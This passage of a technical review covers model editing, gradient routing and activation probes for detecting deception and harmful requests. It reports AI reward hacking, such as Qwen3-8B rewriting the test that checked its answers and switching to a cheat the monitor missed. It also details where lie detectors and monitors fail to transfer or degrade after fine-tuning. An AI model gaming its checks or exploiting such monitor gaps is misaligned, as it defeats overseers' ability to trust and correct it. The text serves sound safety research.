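Here λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. A weight's importance is the average squared gradient of the model's error on 1,000 MMLU questions. Changing a weight with an importance of 4 adds four times as much to the penalty as making the same change to a weight with an importance of 1.

After 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with FisherEdit, the model preferred the right answer for 75.7% of neighbouring facts, compared with 73.3% for AlphaEdit and 72.2% when FisherEdit treated all weights as equally important. The improvement over AlphaEdit is only 2.4 percentage points. Nearly every edit succeeded with all three methods. Assigning importance at random gave worse results, so FisherEdit's importance estimates do help identify which weights to protect. Removing the extra protection from the most important 1% of weights eliminated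 about half of the benefit for neighbouring facts. Scores on six other tests, including one for writing code, stayed stable.

### Editing only in some contexts

Another option is to leave the model's weights alone and change its activations only for certain prompts. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2025), Lee and colleagues compare a prompt's activations with a direction that represents a condition, such as a harmful request. If the match is strong enough, they add a second direction that makes the model refuse, and otherwise they change nothing.

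Applying an intervention only to prompts that meet a condition confines its side effects to those prompts but doesn't eliminate them. A harmless request that resembles a harmful one may also trigger a refusal. The intervention has to run alongside the model, so anyone who has the weights can leave it out.

Some interventions affect certain tasks more than others, even without a separate condition controlling when they apply. Mohapatra and Bassett changed the activations for one fact in a prompt, for example from "absent" to "present", and applied the same change under two instructions. The change affected the answer more when the instruction made that fact relevant. They suggest that measuring how this influence varies with the task could help researchers alter one behaviour while preserving others. They have not tested this on an edit meant for practical use, and if many tasks need the edited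 information, the effect would do little to protect them.

### Training capabilities into separate parts

All these methods start with a model whose capabilities are already mixed together. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a method intended to keep capabilities separate during training. The developer chooses which parts of the network each piece of training data can change, and can later delete the parts that contain an unwanted capability.

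*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) used a version of this technique to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The researchers reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. Training on biology articles could change only these parts. For a tenth of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved parts off so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. After training, they set the reserved parts to zero.

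At the same level of general performance, the resulting model was worse at predicting biology text than models trained without the biology articles. This is probably because other articles also contain some biology, and the reserved parts absorbed much of it. The researchers tested this absorption in a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, with parts reserved for Spanish. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, so these could change any part of the model. After they deleted the reserved parts, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens.

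Removing biology reduced general performance only modestly, to a level an ordinary model could reach with about 5% less computation. But these models are tiny by current standards, and Shilov and colleagues measured only how well they predicted text, not whether they could do anything dangerous.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied the idea to much larger models that had already been trained. They wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. They added two groups of neurons to every MLP block. When a monitor flagged an answer as cheating, training on that answer changed only one group, which they later deleted. Training on other answers changed both groups.

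In one experiment, Qwen3-8B had to solve arithmetic puzzles but could also rewrite the test that checked its answers. A monitor detected only one of three ways to cheat. When the researchers penalised flagged answers, the model learned another way and used it in about 26% of attempts. They also tried gradient routing, which directs chosen training updates into one group of neurons. After they deleted that group, cheating almost disappeared, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before this training. Deleting a group of neurons without routing the training first left cheating at about 22%, so the routing was necessary.

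The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recordings of coding sessions, half of which involved cheating. They then gave it 99 new tasks with a prompt that told it to cheat. It never cheated, whereas the original model cheated on about 30% of tasks and a model trained without routing cheated on 80%. Ward and colleagues note that this may be undesirable in practice because the model no longer follows the user's instructions. The experiment used only one training run for each method.

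Ward and colleagues say these are the largest models on which researchers have tested gradient routing, and that the previous maximum was 5 billion parameters. The method often does worse on the intended task than alternatives such as penalising flagged answers, possibly because the model learns some useful skills in the neurons that researchers later delete. Developers also have to know which capability they want to separate before training, so they can't use gradient routing to isolate a fault they discover afterwards.

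Other training methods separate a model's computations without targeting a particular capability. In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained weight-sparse transformers, in which most weights are zero and each neuron has only a few connections. The circuits for simple tasks were much smaller than those in ordinary models with similar performance. But greater sparsity made models of a given size less capable, and the researchers had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Smaller circuits should make edits easier to target, but an edit could still affect other tasks.

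In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2025), AlKhamissi and colleagues divided the layers of small pretrained models into four experts, for language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge. Removing an expert mainly harmed tasks in its domain. This division is useful for changing a whole domain, but each domain contains many tasks, so an edit to the logic expert could still affect both arithmetic and code.

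### When other parts take over

An edit can also have too little effect because other parts of the model compensate for the part it removed. This is called self-repair, and the backup heads in GPT-2 small are one example. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues found that when they ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches units off during training and so might encourage such redundancy.

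Some self-repair occurs because transformers rescale the residual stream before turning it into an answer, so removing one contribution can increase the effect of the remaining ones. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) describes this effect, along with neurons that compensate in other ways.

Suppose a head normally raises the score of an unwanted answer by 3 logits, but removing it lowers the score by only 1 because other parts of the model compensate. Two thirds of the effect that the edit was meant to remove remains. The edit can still look precise if tests on unrelated tasks find no damage.

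Further training can also bring back unwanted knowledge. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned their models on biology to see how quickly they would relearn it. A model treated with RMU, a method for unlearning after training, took 50 steps to match an ordinary model's performance on biology text. The model trained with gradient routing took 350 steps, as many as a model trained without any articles on biology or related sciences. RMU had apparently suppressed much of the knowledge without removing it.

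### What to measure before release

An engineer should test the target behaviour with reworded prompts and longer answers as well as the prompt used for the edit. Suresh and Hariharan's edited models ranked the new answer higher for more than 99% of facts but often produced incoherent text, although a fault in the evaluation code may be partly responsible. If the edit is meant to remove knowledge, the engineer should also retest the model after brief fine-tuning on the subject.

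An edit that does nothing leaves every neighbour of its target intact, so results for close neighbours mean little without the result for the target. In Yang and colleagues' comparison on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the GRACE method had the best score on neighbouring facts, 78%, but only 22% of its edits succeeded.

Tests of unrelated tasks should cover refusals and other safety behaviours as well as general knowledge. If the model will receive many edits, the engineer should repeat these tests as the edits accumulate, because AlphaEdit's poor results at 5,000 edits would have been hard to predict from its results at 2,000.

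Finally, the engineer should compare the edit with random edits of the same size in the same layers. Mohapatra and Bassett make such controls by shuffling the numbers in an intervention and flipping some of their signs, which preserves its size. Suppose the real edit lowers accuracy on unrelated tasks by 6 points and random edits lower it by 5. Most of the damage then comes from the size of the change, so shrinking the edit would probably help more than changing its direction. If random edits do almost no damage, the real edit's direction is causing the damage, and the engineer should look for other tasks that depend on that direction.

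## Can one monitor cover many tasks?

An engineer who cannot remove an unwanted behaviour without side effects can try to detect it instead. An activation monitor is a probe that scores a model's activations while the model runs and raises a flag when the score is too high. The model computes those activations anyway, so the monitor adds very little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes at Google DeepMind that cost over 10,000 times less than having a language model check each request.

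Shared mechanisms make a model harder to edit but should make it easier to monitor. If a model represents deception the same way in trivia, trading and medical advice, a probe trained on trivia should detect it in all three. If the representation differs by task, the developer needs training data for every task, including ones no one has anticipated.

### Training a probe and setting its threshold

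A linear probe computes

score = w · x + b

Here x is the activation vector at one layer, often averaged over the tokens of a response. Training on labelled examples sets the direction w and the constant b. The probe ignores any activity at right angles to w, so it misses deception that a model represents along a different direction.

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) established a common method for training deception probes. The method places the same true scientific statements after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest, then trains a probe to tell the two cases apart. Because the statements are identical, the probe has to rely on the effect of the instruction.

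To set the threshold, developers often run the probe on a model's answers to ordinary requests and choose the score that only 1% of those answers exceed. They then test the probe, unchanged, on another kind of deception. One measure of transfer is the AUROC, the probability that a random lie scores higher than a random honest answer. An AUROC of 1 means every lie scores higher than every honest answer, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and below 0.5 the probe tends to rank honest answers above lies.

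A high AUROC does not guarantee a useful monitor. Suppose honest answers on a new task score between 0 and 1, and lies score between 2 and 3. The AUROC is 1, but a threshold of 4 carried over from the old task catches none of the lies. Thresholds are also easy to get wrong. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses with 1% false alarms. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found a discrepancy in the released code for setting the threshold, and correcting it reduced the share caught to 73.2%.

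### When bad cases are rare

Suppose that 100 of a million conversations involve deception, and that a monitor catches 95% of these but also flags 1% of the harmless ones:

correct flags: 100 × 0.95 = 95

false alarms: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

Suppose a monitor checks a million cases, 100 of them bad, and catches 95 of the bad ones with a 1% false-alarm rate. It raises 9,999 false alarms, so only about 1 flag in 106 is right. If the false-alarm rate rises to 5% on a new task, the monitor raises 49,995 false alarms and only about 1 flag in 527 is right, even though it catches just as many bad cases. For half of the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.01%. A monitor can therefore transfer well by most academic measures and still be of little use to the people who review its flags.

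### Lies in different settings

The newest evidence suggests that probes for lying transfer unevenly between datasets. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers produced by four open models. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on a single dataset had an average AUROC of 0.983 on that dataset and 0.732 on five others. Six of the 30 transfers were worse than guessing.

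The researchers got better transfer from a role-play direction, computed as the average activation for deceptive characters minus the average for honest ones. It scored 0.916 across datasets without any labelled lies, but in Qwen2.5-72B it did worse than ordinary probes. The hardest dataset contains lies in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. One version of the role-play direction flagged 88% of these lies, but also 95% of the honest denials. It was apparently detecting the words "I do not know" rather than the lie.

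The same dataset shows that a threshold can fail to carry over. A probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions ranked the lies well (AUROC 0.936) but flagged none of the 139 at its preset threshold. Even when Al Zami and colleagues reset the thresholds to allow 1% false alarms on each dataset, none of six detectors caught more than 47% of the lies.

Probes can also confuse lying with disobedience. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) had three models answer factual questions either as a normal assistant or in a role such as a flat-earther or medieval physician. Most of the earlier probes it tested did well on Llama-3.3-70B's answers, but they could have been detecting the role from the prompt. When the true and false answers both followed the same role prompt, the AUROC of the Goldowsky-Dill probe fell from 0.86 to 0.44.

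Another test used a prompt for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The researchers compared the probes' scores for "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong format, and "[11]", which is wrong but in the right format. Nearly all the earlier probes tended to score the wrong answers as more truthful. The researchers then trained a probe on data that included false answers that followed an instruction and true answers that broke it. Its AUROC was 0.98 on the role-play answers that shared a prompt. But they chose its training data to remove these confusions, and it may have others.

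Most training data for deception probes consists of lies that researchers told a model to tell. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares these instructed lies with spontaneous ones, which Llama-3.1-70B told when a scenario gave it an incentive to lie but no instruction. Probes trained on spontaneous deception reached 98% balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged) on instructed deception. Probes trained on instructed deception reached at most 89% on spontaneous deception. The directions for the two kinds of deception had a cosine similarity of about 0.5, so they overlapped only partly. Probes that also had to classify the type of deception transferred much worse. Those trained on instructed examples recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions.

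Lies that a model has learned through fine-tuning seem even harder to detect. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, trained 13 models to hide something, such as knowing the user's gender. They kept only responses in which the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the truth. The Goldowsky-Dill recipe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on prompted lies but 0.52 on these. A probe that reads the model's answer to the follow-up question "Did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. They trained new probes for each model, so outdated probes cannot explain the drop. The threshold was part of the problem, since the Goldowsky-Dill recipe's AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, fell only from 0.91 to 0.75.

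Transfer between subjects is a much easier test than transfer between settings. *Rift* (2026) reports perfect transfer between lies about geography, science and history in a small Qwen model. But all the lies used the same prompt template, so the probe may have learned the template instead. Some encouraging evidence comes from lies that researchers did not plant. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) describes probes as an effective, low-compute way to detect untruthful answers from censored models.

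A set of specialised probes might work better than a universal one. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the best single probe raised AUROC by 0.032 over the baseline, while matching probes to types of deception raised it by 0.108. The second figure is an upper limit, because the researchers matched the probes after seeing the results. A developer would also need to know in advance which kinds of deception to expect.

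### One truth direction or several?

A model may have a common representation even if a probe trained on one task transfers poorly to another. Suppose that lying shifts the model's activations by (1, 1) in one task and by (1, −1) in another. A probe trained only on the first task might learn w = (1, 1), which raises the score by 2 for lies in that task but doesn't change it for lies in the other. A probe trained on both could learn w = (1, 0), which raises the score by 1 in each.

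Ying and colleagues found a pattern like this in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes transferred well between five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction and ethics. They failed on sycophantic lies and on statements made after an instruction to pretend to be dishonest, but a single probe trained on all the kinds did well on all of them. The researchers conclude that truth directions range from general to specific, and that training a probe on one kind of truth produces a mixture of general and specific directions.

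The similarity between two probes' directions predicted transfer almost perfectly when it gave more weight to directions along which the activations vary a lot. This weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. Steering along the general truth direction slightly reduced the model's preference for right answers, while steering along specific directions increased it. The general direction may therefore be useful to a monitor even if the model doesn't use it to produce truthful answers.

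Pandey, who defined sycophancy differently, reports that probes for sycophancy detected lying with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models, but only 0.61 in a fourth.

This debate goes back to 2023, when Azaria and Mitchell, and Marks and Tegmark, showed that simple classifiers could separate true from false statements using a model's activations. Levinstein and Herrmann objected that such classifiers could fail on negated statements. In 2024, Bürger and colleagues trained classifiers on statements with and without negation, and argued that a common truth direction exists. A similar approach worked for Ying and colleagues, who also varied the training data so that a narrower cue was no longer enough.

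### Monitors for harmful requests

Companies can also use activation monitors to detect misuse by people. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on the 450 prompts of XSTest to detect harmful requests. The harmless requests in XSTest, such as how to "kill" a Python process, use the same alarming words as the harmful ones. In four base models, the probes had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for a classifier that used only the text.

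On prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, the probes' AUROCs fell to between 0.67 and 0.84, and the text classifier's fell to 0.64. The thresholds transferred worse, and those that caught 90% of harmful XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of harmful OR-Bench prompts.

Kramár and colleagues faced a similar problem with prompt length when they built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. A plain linear probe averages its score over all tokens. If ten tokens score 10 and the rest score 0, the average is 1 in a prompt of 100 tokens but 0.0001 in a prompt of a million.

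Their preferred probe instead takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens, so harmless text elsewhere does not dilute the score. They chose its threshold by minimising a weighted error rate on separate data. A false alarm on ordinary requests counted ten times as much as a missed attack, and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless question about security. The table compares the results with those from asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify each prompt:

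| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary requests flagged | Harmless security requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 11.4% |
| Preferred probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 14.1% |

The model may represent the relevant property in both short and long prompts, but the linear probe combines the evidence badly. Using the maximum score can cause false alarms, since a longer prompt has more chances to score high by accident. One of the other designs flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The preferred probe still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of a conversation. These findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind now uses in Gemini.

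A probe that takes little compute can leave some or all of the final decisions to a language model. Suppose that, in the earlier example, a language model reviews every flag and confirms 95% of the correct ones but only 5% of the false alarms. About 90 correct flags and 500 false alarms remain, so about 1 flag in 6.5 is correct. Kramár and colleagues used a probe and sent the 8% of prompts where it was least certain to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower error rate than either method alone, although the margins of error were wide.

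The calculation assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) gives some support for this. It tested a linear probe of Claude Sonnet 4's activations on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to obtain information about weapons of mass destruction. Errors by the probe and a separate classifier were more independent of each other than errors by two separate classifiers.

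### Fiction and talk about deception

A shared representation can also cause false alarms. A feature that is active when a model deceives its user may also be active when it writes a villain's dialogue, summarises a fraud trial or explains how a scam works. In the last three cases, the model may well be representing deception without deceiving anyone. According to Al Zami and colleagues, earlier probes have responded to scenarios about deception rather than to deception itself.

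Monitors for harmful requests have the same weakness. Kramár and colleagues' preferred probe flagged harmless security requests about ten times as often as ordinary requests. Tsatsos trained probes that, at their default threshold, flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, but at most 3% of everyday instructions.

Even a small share of such conversations can add a lot of work for reviewers. Suppose that 2% of the million conversations in the earlier example are stories about liars, and that the monitor flags 30% of them. This would add about 5,800 false alarms, so 1 flag in 167 would be correct, down from 1 in 106.

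Developers could include stories among the honest training examples, but that might make the probe miss lies told in character. von Klinski and colleagues count false statements in role-play as lies because they can mislead a user whatever the model's reason for making them. A probe trained to that definition should flag a character in a novel who claims the Earth is flat. Developers have to decide whether such a flag is a false alarm before they choose the training data.

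### After the model changes

Fine-tuning can move the representation that a monitor reads, even if the model keeps the information. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes for a text's authorship transferred between original and post-trained models with little loss when they read activations at the text itself. They transferred less well at the position where the model forms its answer.

Tsatsos found that probes for harmful requests still worked after further training changed the model's activations. Instruction tuning, and training on a stronger model's reasoning, rotated the direction between safe and unsafe prompts by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUROCs of probes trained beforehand changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest. In a simple geometric model where safe and unsafe activations form two round clouds, a probe whose direction is off by θ keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation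 between them. At 30 degrees it keeps 87%, which would reduce an AUROC of 0.93 only to about 0.90.

Other updates do more damage. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, froze probes for four properties in two models and tested them after 12 kinds of update. Quantization, which stores weights less precisely to save memory, lowered the AUROC by at least 0.05 in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA did so in 43% of cases, and fine-tuning a quantized model in 54%. Probes for private information were the most fragile, and probes for whether a request should be refused were the most stable. Practical losses can also be larger than a small change in AUROC suggests. For harmful requests, the median AUROC fell by only 0.024, but the share of those requests caught at a 1% false alarm rate fell by 10 percentage points.

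Probes retrained on the updated models recovered nearly all the lost performance, so the information had usually moved rather than disappeared. Duan also found a repair that needs no new labels. The method runs the same prompts through both versions of the model, fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the result. In a separate test, it repaired all 111 cases that needed it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of continued training, and that a similar map restored them. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) instead makes probes less sensitive to such shifts from the start, by basing them on comparisons with reference inputs. After a Qwen model was fine-tuned on refusals, these probes lost 1.2 points or less on average, while standard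 probes lost up to 8.1 points.

Realignment restores the old probe but does not make it more general. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of Llama-70B, but only 0.62 in the chat version. They trained separate probes for each version, so post-training had apparently changed how sycophantic lies relate to other kinds of lie. But in Pandey's study, training two models to be less sycophantic barely affected transfer between sycophancy and lying.

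After fine-tuning, a developer should therefore test the monitor on every task it covers and reset its threshold using the new model's answers to ordinary requests. If the monitor performs worse, realignment is an easy first repair. If that fails, retraining with labels may be necessary.

These studies did not test edits to individual facts. An edit to one MLP block, as in ROME, doesn't change the activations in earlier layers for the same text, so a probe on those layers needs no retraining. A probe on a later layer needs retesting, especially after many edits, which can rotate some of the strongest directions in the model's weights.
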